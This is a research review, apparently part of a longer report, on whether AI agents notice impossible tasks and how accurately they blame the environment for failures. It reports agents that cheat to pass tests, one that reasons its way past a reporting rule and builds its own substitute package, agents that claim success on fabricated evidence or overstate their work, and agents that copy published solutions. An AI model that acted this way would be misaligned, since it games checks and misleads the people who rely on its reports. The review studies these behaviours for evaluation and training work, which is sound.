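Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested whether agents notice that a task is impossible. They started from four tool-use benchmarks in which each task comes with a fixed list of tools. They had three strong models attempt the tasks and identified the tools that every successful run had used. Their method, FeasiGen, removes those tools, which produced 1,036 tasks that should be impossible. Two reviewers checked 283 of these and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible. In about half of the rejected cases, a remaining tool could do the same job as a removed one.

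Nine models then received the impossible tasks with an instruction to check feasibility before starting. If a tool was missing, they were to reply STOP and name it. The hit rate is the share of impossible tasks on which a model stopped, whether or not it named the right tool. The table shows six of the nine models. BFCL tests function calls, and τ-bench is the customer-service benchmark described earlier.

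| Model | Hit rate, average of four benchmarks | BFCL | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.5% | 76.2% | 64.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.7% | 74.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 55.3% | 74.2% | 32.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.4% | 71.2% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.6% | 70.6% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.1% | 50.3% | 2.8% |

Even the best model, GPT-5.5, carried on with 23.5% of the impossible tasks. The range is widest on τ-bench, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash stopped on one of 107 tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the longer chains of dependent steps in τ-bench make a missing tool harder to notice.

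Hit rates in ordinary benchmark runs could be lower than these, because the agent is usually not told to look for missing tools. They could also be higher, because an agent explaining a failure has already tried the task and seen what went wrong.

Cheng and colleagues do not report how often models called a feasible task impossible. If the models had the same instruction on the original tasks, their success rates there set an upper limit on these errors, because a model can't solve a task it refuses. GPT-5.5 solved 83.3% of the original BFCL tasks, so it wrongly refused at most 16.7% of them. On τ-bench it solved only 19.4%, so the limit is 80.6%, which is too high to be of much use.

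The paper's most striking improvement came when one model planned the work and another carried it out. The best pair carried on with only 2.6% of the impossible tasks, while its planner, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, had carried on with 57.8% when it worked alone. Cheng and colleagues attribute the improvement to planning, which makes a model list the tools it needs before it starts. But the improvement is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because they ran the pairs only on impossible tasks, where a planner that rejected every task would have had a perfect score.

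The researchers also suspect that some models had memorized answers, because the models completed tasks without the required tool. In 91 of 100 such cases they checked, the model gave an answer without calling any required tool. If the answer was correct, carrying on broke the instruction but did not make the agent fail. However, for every model, the number of tasks it reportedly completed correctly equals the number on which it carried on (223 for GPT-5.5). That would mean no model ever carried on and failed, yet the paper also reports the average cost of such failures.

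### Packages that agents could not obtain

The fault in Matter's own experiments resembled a common natural one, a software package that will not install. The agents had to set up code repositories so that their tests would pass. Two repositories needed a package from a server the agent could not reach or log in to. Their tests could not pass legitimately, so Matter counted any pass as cheating. A third repository served as a control because the agent could set it up with the supplied files.

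Matter first tested two models, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, in a simple custom scaffold. Each model ran 16 times on the impossible repositories in each condition. With no special rules, both models cheated in all 16 runs, although they could have described the problem in their closing message. Adding only a reporting tool made no difference, and neither model used it in any of 48 runs, including those on the control.

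Clearer instructions had a large effect. In one condition, agents had the reporting tool and a policy that explicitly prohibited replacing a missing package. GPT-5.6 Luna reported the problem in all 16 runs, while Qwen3.5-Plus still cheated in 2. In another condition, the agent had a direct rule to stop and explain what it could not obtain, and reporting through the tool ended the run. Qwen3.5-Plus reported the problem in 15 of 16 runs and reached the step limit in the other.

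Matter then tried this last combination with Qwen3.5-Plus in two existing scaffolds, Repo2Run and SetupX. In some conditions the agent reported a problem by writing a text command, and in others by making a native tool call, which is a structured request in the model's built-in format.

| Scaffold | Condition | Runs that reported the problem | Runs that cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repo2Run | No changes | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
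| Repo2Run | Rule, reporting by text command | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Repo2Run | Rule, reporting by native tool call | 4 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Repo2Run | The same, with less emphasis on passing tests | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| SetupX | No changes | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| SetupX | Rule, reporting by text command | 9 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| SetupX | Rule, reporting by native tool call | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

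The model and the missing packages were the same throughout, yet the hit rate ranged from 0% to 100%. A hit rate measured in one scaffold may therefore be a poor predictor of the same model's hit rate in another. The samples are small and include only two impossible repositories, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

The hit rate counts only what agents report, which can be much less than what they notice. In an earlier experiment with SetupX, an agent wrote that the rule required it to report that the environment could not be configured. It then reconsidered and, instead of reporting the problem, created its own replacement, which it described as "providing the missing dependency that the project requires".

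No agent reported a problem on the control repository, including in the 64 simple-scaffold runs where a reporting tool was available. Zero reports in 64 runs is compatible with a true reporting rate of up to about 5%. But all 64 runs succeeded, so they don't measure how often an agent wrongly blames the environment for a failure.

### Tests that contradict the instruction

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses coding tasks whose tests the researchers altered to contradict the instruction. An agent that follows the instruction fails the tests, so a pass counts as cheating. According to Matter's summary, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the simple tasks, and on 1% when told to stop and report contradictory tests. On tasks in larger repositories, telling it to do this lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%. Giving agents the option to ask for human help lowered it to 9%.

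These figures put an upper limit on the hit rate but don't measure it. If agents that cheat make no report, GPT-5 reported at most 46% of the contradictions in the larger repositories after it was given the instruction. The true share could be lower, because an agent can avoid cheating without reporting anything. This happened when Matter adapted the instruction from *ImpossibleBench* but provided no reporting tool. Qwen3.5-Plus cheated in 3 of 16 runs, and in the other 13 it kept working until it reached the step limit.

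*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) looked for such contradictions before any agent started work. One model reads the instruction and the code, but not the tests, and writes a precise specification in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. A second model translates the tests into Lean. A third connects the two, and Lean then checks whether a program that follows the specification could pass the tests.

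In one Django task, for example, the instruction requires four-digit years, but the altered test expects the year 1 to appear as "001". The specification produces "0001", so Lean can prove that any program following it fails the test. The proof shows that the specification and the translated test conflict, but not whether they represent the original task correctly.

Biyani and Dvijotham tested this method on 349 SWE-bench tasks, each in an altered and an unaltered version. For comparison, they asked GPT-5.6 Sol directly whether the tests fitted the instruction and took the majority of five answers.

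| Method and model | Contradictions found | Contradictions missed | Undecided | Unaltered tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard, Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| SpecGuard, Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| SpecGuard, Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |
| SpecGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| Direct question, GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.2% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% |

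SpecGuard found some of the contradictions by running the specification, without a complete proof. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it proved 51.1% of all the contradictions. Asking the model directly found about as many contradictions as SpecGuard did with the same model, but the model never answered that it was undecided, so it declared every contradictory task it missed to be sound.

The last column may overstate the errors, because some unaltered SWE-bench tasks have real defects. SpecGuard and the direct question assess a task before anyone attempts it, so their results measure neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate of an agent explaining why it failed.

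A proof can also reach the right verdict by a faulty argument, and so can an agent that says a task is broken. A reviewer checked 60 of the proofs and judged 52 faithful to the task, 2 weak and 6 spurious. In a task from the plotting library matplotlib, the altered test did contradict the instruction, but the proof would have come out the same whatever the test required.

### Blockers and false premises in failed runs

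Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied failures on Terminal-Bench without planting any defects. They collected runs by seven models in three scaffolds, on 89 tasks, and analysed the 1,184 that failed. For each, they identified the error that determined the failure. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people independently reviewed every failed run and resolved their disagreements. The two reviewers agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label).

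| Origin of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Misused information | 57.9% |
| Missing knowledge or skill | 32.8% |
| External blocker in the environment | 8.8% |
| Other | 0.6% |

Zhao and colleagues combine the last two rows into an environment category of 9.4%. The largest group within misused information is false premises, in which the agent acted on an unchecked assumption about the task or environment. False premises account for 30.7% of all failures, more than three times as many as external blockers.

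An agent can misread a real error message and make a false claim about its environment. In one task, an agent had to create a shared directory with particular access rights. It tried to use `sudo`, a program for running commands with administrator rights, and received the message that `sudo` was not found, because the program was not installed. The agent wrongly concluded that it lacked permission, wrote that it was blocked, and built the directory in the wrong place.

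Nobody counted how often agents in the failed runs blamed the environment, so the percentages don't give a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. External blockers started less than a tenth of these failures, so an agent that blamed a blocker after every failure would have been wrong more than 90% of the time.

The 9.4% is also not the share of failures caused by defects. Zhao and colleagues planned 5,040 runs across 240 tasks but excluded 1,197 that ended abnormally or never finished, mainly because of infrastructure and harness problems. Some of the excluded runs probably had a real environment fault. The study's categories also don't cover hidden tests that reject correct work, so annotators would probably have blamed the agent for such failures. However, some external blockers may be deliberate rules rather than defects.

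In many failed runs, the agent probably never blames the environment. Only 18% of failed runs ended with the agent stopping or declaring failure soon after the run had become unrecoverable. In 26%, the agent claimed success based on fabricated evidence. An agent that claims success doesn't blame the task, even if a defect made it fail. The missing claims lower the hit rate when a defect caused the failure, and the false-alarm rate when the agent was at fault.

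### The accuracy of agents' other statements

Agents also make many claims that are easier to check than an explanation of a failure. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined the written reasoning of four open-weight models in 400 runs on SWE-Bench Pro. A language model extracted 76,537 claims about the task and the original code. A model-based agent then checked each claim against the repository and library documentation, without seeing the run's grade.

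The agent that checked the claims rejected 11.2% of them. Two researchers reviewed 896 of the rejections and confirmed 86.3% of them, so at least 9.6% of all claims were false. The rate could be higher because nobody checked the claims the agent accepted.

The models were wrong less often about what the task required than about how software behaves. The checking agent rejected 5.5% of claims about requirements, 13.5% of claims about the original code, and 14.7% of claims about how a proposed fix would work. Most of the confirmed errors were about functions and files that exist but behave differently from how the model described them.

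Environment claims often include a statement about how software behaves, so the 13.5% is more relevant to them than the overall rate. But neither figure estimates how often environment claims are correct. Wang, Huang and colleagues excluded statements about test status, and most of the claims they checked describe code that the agent could read. Explaining a failure also requires identifying its cause, for which the agent may have no direct evidence.

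The researchers read the reasoning behind all 188 incorrect patches and traced 127 (68%) at least partly to a false claim. When they replayed a run up to its submission and corrected such a claim, the agent fixed the related fault 89% of the time. But correcting all the relevant claims in a run made only 22 of the 188 patches pass, because other faults remained or the tests didn't cover the corrected behaviour.

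False claims were almost as common in successful runs, 96.7% of which contained at least one. Finding a false statement in an agent's reasoning is therefore not enough to show that the mistake caused the agent's failure.

If an agent blames the environment, the user would most likely read this in its final report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 final reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. One researcher labeled each report by comparing it with the record of the work, and another verified the labels. Of these reports, 37.24% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence.

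A smaller share of individual claims were unfaithful. Yang and colleagues don't report this share directly, but they tested an automated detector on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports, and the detector's published scores imply that 484 (20.5%) were unfaithful. This is about twice the 9.6% for claims in written reasoning, but the two studies cover different models and kinds of work. Yang and colleagues also counted unsupported claims as unfaithful, while Wang, Huang and colleagues counted only claims that the evidence contradicted.

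Yang and colleagues classified the errors in 339 separate claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69.3% of these claims, the agent had overstated its success. No category covers falsely blaming a test or the environment. The closest category is unsupported causal explanations, which has 25 claims (7.4%). In one of these, an agent working on an audio program stated that a particular browser function produced a stream without sound. The agent's observations didn't isolate that function as the cause, so it might have blamed a function that was working correctly.

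The 7.4% can't be used as a rate of false blame, because it includes unsupported explanations of every kind and the sample depends on which claims users noticed and challenged. False blame may be under-represented, since disputing a claim that an outside component is broken usually takes more investigation than disputing a claim of success after seeing the program crash.

### Why planted defects may be easier to notice

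Most of the hit rates above come from planted defects that an agent can see. A missing tool is left off a list in the instructions, and an unreachable package produces an error when the agent tries to install it. In the coding benchmarks, the defects that most often cause correct work to be rejected are in hidden tests. An agent that stops 76.5% of the time when a tool is missing might never suspect that a hidden test requires a function name the task doesn't mention.

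Planted defects also tend to be contradictions or complete absences, whereas natural ones are often omissions. SpecGuard's results suggest that this difference affects detection. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it found 60.3% of the contradictions when the altered test checked behaviour that the instruction specifies, but only 39.9% when the instruction didn't mention that behaviour. In one task of the second kind, the instruction was about joining matrices, but the altered test expected a wrong result from multiplying them. Biyani and Dvijotham consider an undecided verdict correct in such cases, because the instruction alone doesn't determine what the result should be.

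SpecGuard, again with GPT-5.6 Sol, was also tested on 22 natural contradictions collected from recent GitHub projects. It found 9 (41%), wrongly cleared 1, and left 12 undecided. That is below the 57.0% it found on the altered tasks, but with 22 cases the uncertainty range is about 23% to 61%, so the difference may be chance. People had already noticed and described these 22 test errors, so they may be clearer than a typical natural defect.

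The way researchers select tasks can help too. Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks that three strong models had all solved with the same essential tools, so the missing tool was usually the only serious obstacle. Natural defects are more common among tasks that agents fail, where an agent may also be struggling with the work itself. Planted defects can also look artificial. Matter made its test repositories more realistic after an agent remarked that one seemed to be only a test setup.

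Some planted defects are harder to notice than natural ones. An altered test may differ from the original by a single digit among dozens of checks, while a natural fault such as a full disk can interrupt every command. Experiments with planted defects are probably most informative about natural faults of the same visible kind, such as missing packages and blocked servers. They are much less informative about hidden tests.

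### Explaining a failure and auditing someone else's

An auditor usually has more information than the agent that failed. In the vuls task from SWE-Bench Pro, for example, only the auditing model could see which name the hidden test expected. The precision of such an audit therefore doesn't measure the precision of agents' own claims.

An agent's explanation can also repeat the mistake that caused the failure. The agent without `sudo` believed it lacked permission, and would probably have given that as the reason if asked. Zhao and colleagues found that in 24% of failed runs, the agent mainly tried to fix the wrong problem after the run had become unrecoverable. These agents had noticed that something was wrong but misidentified the cause. An auditor who starts from the full record doesn't have to accept the agent's premise and can see later evidence against it.

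An outside model can be unreliable even with access to the record. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the first part of a run and decide whether it was already beyond recovery. It was right in 82% of the cases it flagged, but even with the task's requirements it found only 28.8% of the runs that were beyond recovery. It found 38% of the runs that failed because of the environment when it knew only the task's name, and 42% when it also had the requirements. For runs in which the agent had ignored a requirement, it found 3% and 22%. Environment problems are apparently easier to recognize from an agent's behaviour than mistakes about the task.

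Yang and colleagues' detector did better at a narrower job, comparing an agent's finished report with the complete record of its work. About 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful, and it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims. When another instance of the same model, GPT-6 Astra, was simply asked to look for unfaithful claims, the figures were 79% and 60%. A similar check could establish whether a download really failed or a program really ran out of memory, but not whether a hidden test was fair, because the record doesn't contain that test.

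The instructions also differ, since an auditor is told to find faults and an agent is usually told to make the tests pass. In Matter's experiments, Qwen3.5-Plus reported the missing package in 4 of 16 runs, and in all 16 when the prompt put less emphasis on passing tests.

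## From a defect rate to the chance that a claim is accurate

Without a direct measurement, the precision of agents' claims can still be estimated roughly. The estimate starts with the share of an agent's failures that fall on defective tasks and adjusts it for the fact that the agent made a claim.

### The share of failures that fall on defective tasks

Let d be the defect rate, q the chance that an agent fails a defective task, and s the chance that it solves a sound one. Of all attempts, a share dq fail on defective tasks and a share (1 − d)(1 − s) fail on sound ones. If the defect caused every failure on a defective task, then:

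defect share of failures = dq / (dq + (1 − d)(1 − s))

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks and 160 are defective, which is near the low end of the range for screened coding benchmarks. Suppose also that an agent fails 90% of the defective tasks, or 144. If it solves half of the 840 sound tasks, it fails the other 420, so 144 of its 564 failures (26%) are on defective tasks. If it instead solves 95% of the sound tasks, it fails only 42 of them, so 144 of its 186 failures (77%) are on defective tasks.

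Both agents fail the same number of defective tasks, but the stronger one makes far fewer mistakes. It is therefore more likely to be right when it blames a task for a failure, even if it is no better at diagnosing failures.

An agent's complaint is more credible on an easy task than on a hard one only if easy and hard tasks are equally likely to be defective. On SWE-bench Verified, Aggarwal and Hu flagged 13% of the tasks that annotators expected to take less than 15 minutes, but 58% of those expected to take more than an hour. With the success rates they report for the top 30 submissions, the formula gives a share of about 57% for the quick tasks and 78% for the long ones.

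The formula also needs a defect rate that includes only defects that can make correct work fail. Zhang and colleagues found defects in 39% of the τ²-bench tasks they audited, but none that made correct work fail. Using 39% for d would put the stronger agent's share at 92%, even though none of the defects found would excuse a failure.

A defect rate measured on tasks that models failed is also the wrong input, because the formula already accounts for defective tasks being more common among failures. Replacing OpenAI's 16.4% for all of SWE-bench Verified with its 59.4% for hard tasks would raise the weaker agent's share from 26% to 72%.

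### What the claim adds

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is accurate are the odds from the first step multiplied by the hit rate over the false-alarm rate:

odds that the claim is accurate = dq / ((1 − d)(1 − s)) × hit rate / false-alarm rate

Suppose both agents blame the task in 50% of their failures on defective tasks and in 10% of their failures on sound ones. The weaker agent makes 72 claims about defective tasks and 42 about sound ones, so its precision is 63% (72 of 114). The stronger agent also makes 72 claims about defective tasks but only about 4 about sound ones, so its precision is 94%.

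If an agent blames the task equally often in both situations, its claims don't help distinguish between them. If each agent blamed the task in 30% of all its failures, the weaker agent would be right 26% of the time and the stronger one 77%, the same as the shares from the first step.

The table shows how precision varies. Its values are illustrations, not measurements, and q is 90% throughout.

| Defect rate | Success rate on sound tasks | Defect share of failures | Precision if the hit rate is twice the false-alarm rate | Precision if it is five times |
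|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 9% | 16% | 32% |
| 5% | 95% | 49% | 65% | 83% |
| 16% | 50% | 26% | 41% | 63% |
| 16% | 95% | 77% | 87% | 94% |
| 25% | 50% | 38% | 55% | 75% |
| 25% | 95% | 86% | 92% | 97% |

The last two columns are the least certain because measured hit rates range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, its instructions and its scaffold.

### Lenient and strict standards

The figures so far use a lenient standard, under which a claim is accurate if the task has some defect that can block correct work. Under a strict standard, the defect the agent named must be real and must have caused the failure.

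An agent can fail a defective task because its own work was wrong. If the weaker agent would get half of the defective tasks wrong even with fair tests, then only 40 of the 90 percentage points in its failure rate on these tasks are due to the defects. The defects then account for 64 of its 564 failures, or 11% instead of 26%. For the stronger agent, the same correction lowers the share only from 77% to 73%, because it seldom gets a task wrong when the tests are fair.

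Aggarwal and Hu's data show this gap. With a defect rate of 23% and the success rates of the top 30 submissions, the formula predicts that about 64% of those submissions' failures are on flagged tasks, close to the actual 63% (2,434 of 3,838). But judging by the regraded patches, overly strict tests caused only 26% to 35% of all failures. With the illustrative hit rate of 50% and false-alarm rate of 10%, precision would be 90% if a claim counts as accurate on any flagged task, but 63% to 73% if it counts only when an overly strict test caused the failure.

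An agent can also correctly say that a task is broken but misidentify the defect. This is likely to be common in coding benchmarks, where most of the defects that reject correct work are in hidden tests. Suppose an agent can notice only a fifth of the defects that block it, about 29 of the 144, and correctly reports half of these, making 14 accurate claims. In 10% of its other failures, it blames something harmless, such as a warning during installation. About 12 of these mistaken claims are about tasks that happen to have a hidden defect.

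| Agent | Claims in total | Precision, lenient standard | Precision, naming the right defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves 50% of sound tasks | 68 | 38% | 21% |
| Solves 95% of sound tasks | 30 | 86% | 48% |

The strong agent's claim would be a good reason to inspect the task, but it would not reliably identify what needs repair. If agents could not notice any of the defects, none of their claims would meet the strict standard, but 77% of the strong agent's claims would still meet the lenient one.

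Models that audit benchmarks also flag broken tasks more often than they identify the fault. Park (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?*, tested such models on defects that benchmark maintainers later acknowledged. Crediting a model with finding the defect whenever it flagged the task overstated its detection rate by up to 54 percentage points. GPT-5.4 in Codex correctly identified 35% to 60% of the defects, depending on the set of tasks.

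Locating the source of a failure in a long record can be harder still. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that current reasoning models were generally less than 10% accurate at naming which agent or step caused a failure in a multi-agent system. This figure shouldn't be used as the precision of environment claims, because naming the agent or step is a more detailed task than deciding whether the task or the agent was at fault.

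### Which way models err

The illustration gives both agents the same hit and false-alarm rates, but models differ in how readily they blame the task. Park found that when GPT-5.4 had access to the grading harness, it tended to blame its own code instead of the benchmark, while Gemini mostly did not. An agent with GPT-5.4's tendency would have a low hit rate, but its rare complaints might be quite reliable.

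Hu, Shukla and Huang, in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found the opposite tendency in weaker models, which blamed the task too often and wrote plausible defences of the agent. In their system, AutoTriage, a model investigates another agent's failed run and decides whether the agent or the task was at fault. The best configuration used GPT-5.2 Codex and could run code in an isolated environment. Its agreement with human judgments (Cohen's kappa of 0.83) was close to the agreement between people (0.93).

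The two results may differ because Park's model examined a task it could try to solve itself, while AutoTriage judged an attempt it had not made. A weak agent makes more mistakes, and if it also blames the task for a larger share of them, its complaints are less credible on both counts.

### Repeated runs and remembered answers

The formulas can make results look more certain than the data support, because runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Most of the rest was run-to-run variation.

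Under the lenient standard, whether a claim is right depends only on the task, so 200 claims about 10 tasks are barely more informative than 10 claims, one per task. Aggarwal and Hu allowed for this by resampling whole tasks when they estimated the uncertainty in their 61% pass rate for regraded patches, which gave a range of 52% to 69%. Treating the 2,186 patches as independent would have given a range of about 59% to 63%.

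Contamination affects the first step, because an agent that remembers an unstated detail can pass a defective task. The assumed failure rate of 90% on defective tasks is therefore probably too high for recent models. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, failed at most 37% of the 82 tasks that OpenAI found defective in SWE-bench Verified. If the stronger agent failed 40% of the defective tasks instead of 90%, the share of its failures that occur on defective tasks would fall from 77% to 60%.

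But a model that remembers answers also fails fewer sound tasks. If memory raised the stronger agent's success rate on those from 95% to 98%, the share would return to 79%. The effect therefore depends on whether the failure rate falls more on defective tasks or on sound ones. Aggarwal and Hu suggest separating memory from inference by asking models to supply the missing details from the issue, with and without the repository, and by comparing models released at different times.

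### Training environments

Developers also use tasks like these for reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by having it attempt tasks and making the behaviour that earns high grades more likely. Defect rates can be much higher in training tasks than in screened benchmarks. For example, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* reports a rate of 43% to 48% for SWE-Gym.

A high defect rate makes even a weak agent's complaint fairly credible under the lenient standard. Suppose a model in training solves 30% of sound tasks and fails 95% of defective ones. If 45% of tasks are defective, about 53% of its failures fall on defective tasks, compared with 21% if 16% are defective. But the model would have failed most of those defective tasks even if they had been sound, so at the 45% rate the defect is the deciding cause of only about 14% of its failures.

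Hu and colleagues point out that treating these failures as the agent's errors adds noise to training. Another version of *Verifying the Verifiers* attributed 158 cases and found that defect rates varied significantly between the two benchmarks it examined, so a developer can't safely apply one benchmark's rate to another.

Ignoring every failure that the agent blames on the environment would give it an incentive to blame the task, because it would escape a penalty whether or not the claim was true. Suppose the hit rate rose from 50% to 90% as a result, and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 60%. With the defect rate back at 16%, precision would fall from 63% to 34% for the agent that solves half of the sound tasks, and from 94% to 84% for the one that solves 95%. A developer could avoid this incentive by excusing only failures that an independent check traces to a defect.

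### Flaky tests and unrelated build failures

Programmers also have to decide whether a failed test is their fault. Sometimes the test is flaky, meaning it can both pass and fail on the same code.

At Google in 2016, 1.5% of test runs gave a flaky result, but about 84% of the changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test (Micco, 2016, *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*). The reason is the same as for the strong agent. Most code changes don't break a given test, so false failures can outnumber real ones even at a low rate. The 84% likely overstates the share of false failures, since a flaky test can also fail because of a real bug. Micco reports that developers sometimes dismissed a failure as flaky and later found that their code had caused it.

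*Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) provides the closest human comparison for how often an agent is right when it blames the environment. It covers automated builds, which compile and test new code, in 1,960 Java projects. Excluding builds that were only waiting for approval, developers re-ran 52,610 builds, and 67.73% of these changed outcome with no change to the code. If developers re-ran a build because they suspected that the code was not at fault, they were right about two thirds of the time.

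That figure could be too low, because a permanently missing package fails on every run and doesn't count as flaky. Some developers may also have stopped re-running builds too early, since 29% of the flaky builds needed more than one re-run before the outcome changed. The figure could also be too high, because new code can cause an intermittent failure, and because developers re-ran only about 1% of all builds, probably those that looked most suspicious.

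In *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?*, Huang, da Costa and colleagues (2026) examined a random sample of 383 build failures from seven Apache projects and found that developers had explicitly described 45 (12%) as unrelated to their change. This figure measures how often developers made the claim, not how often they were right. It also includes failures caused by a colleague's earlier change, which may reflect real bugs in the project.

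*Cross-Project Flakiness* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 1,105 tests that were flaky in some OpenStack projects and stable in others. Flaky tests also tend to fail together. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) found that 75% of 810 flaky tests in 24 Java projects belonged to groups with shared causes, averaging 13.5 tests each. Several failures at once may therefore have a single cause outside the new code.

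Companies can remove many false failures before an agent sees them. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowAgent, a Google system that repairs failing tests but skips those that are known to be flaky or were already failing. These and other filters excluded 70% of 2.57 million changes with failing tests, although many were excluded for other reasons, such as their size. The environment is less likely to be at fault in the remaining failures, so an agent needs better evidence to blame it. FlowAgent's repair prompt also requires code edits and forbids explanations, so the agent has nowhere to say that the environment is at fault.

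The benchmark estimates don't apply directly to ordinary software work. A programming agent can often read and re-run the tests it fails, which should help it notice defects. But a new feature has no reference solution to check the agent's complaint about a test against.

### Checking a single claim

The quickest check in a benchmark is to re-run the reference solution in a fresh container with the same limits. If the solution fails, something is broken, but it may not be what stopped the agent. One run may not be enough, because tests can be flaky. Dan and colleagues removed 16 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro because their lists of required tests named a whole file, so an unrelated flaky test in that file could fail a correct solution.

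If the reference solution passes, a missing package or a low memory limit is less likely to be the cause. But the tests may still reject other correct solutions, and the fault may have arisen only in the agent's run. In 13 runs by Dan and colleagues, the agent rebuilt part of a project with its scaffold's version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript. The grader used a different version and crashed. An agent that blamed the environment would have been right about the crash, even though the reference solution passes. Grading the agent's code changes on a clean copy of the task would help reveal this kind of fault.

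Other agents' failures can show whether the tests demand something unstated. If several agents solve a task in different ways, all follow the instruction, and all fail at the same line of a test, that line probably demands something the instruction doesn't state. If they fail at different points, the task may just be hard. Ten runs of one model are weaker evidence than single runs of several models, because the same model tends to repeat its mistakes.

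When another agent passes a task, that counts against a claim that the task is defective only if the agent solved it without copying the answer. Dan and colleagues found that one model had copied published solutions on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it passed. When they blocked its access to GitHub, it passed only 237 of those 351.

The most direct way to check a claim that a task has hidden requirements is to have someone solve the task from its text alone, as engineers did for the repaired SWE-Bench Pro tasks. If a solution meets the instruction but fails the tests, the task is defective. One passing solution is weaker evidence that the task is sound, so having two or three people solve it separately would make the check more reliable.

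To meet the strict standard, a reviewer also has to repair the defect the agent named and regrade the agent's original work. Aggarwal and Hu did this with django-12308, where the issue asks for a read-only field to display valid JSON, a common data format. The hidden test also requires a particular display for data that can't be stored as JSON. When they removed that requirement, all 20 failed patches they regraded passed. An agent that had blamed the requirement would therefore have been right about both the defect and its effect. If it had blamed a slow container instead, it would have been right only that the task was broken.
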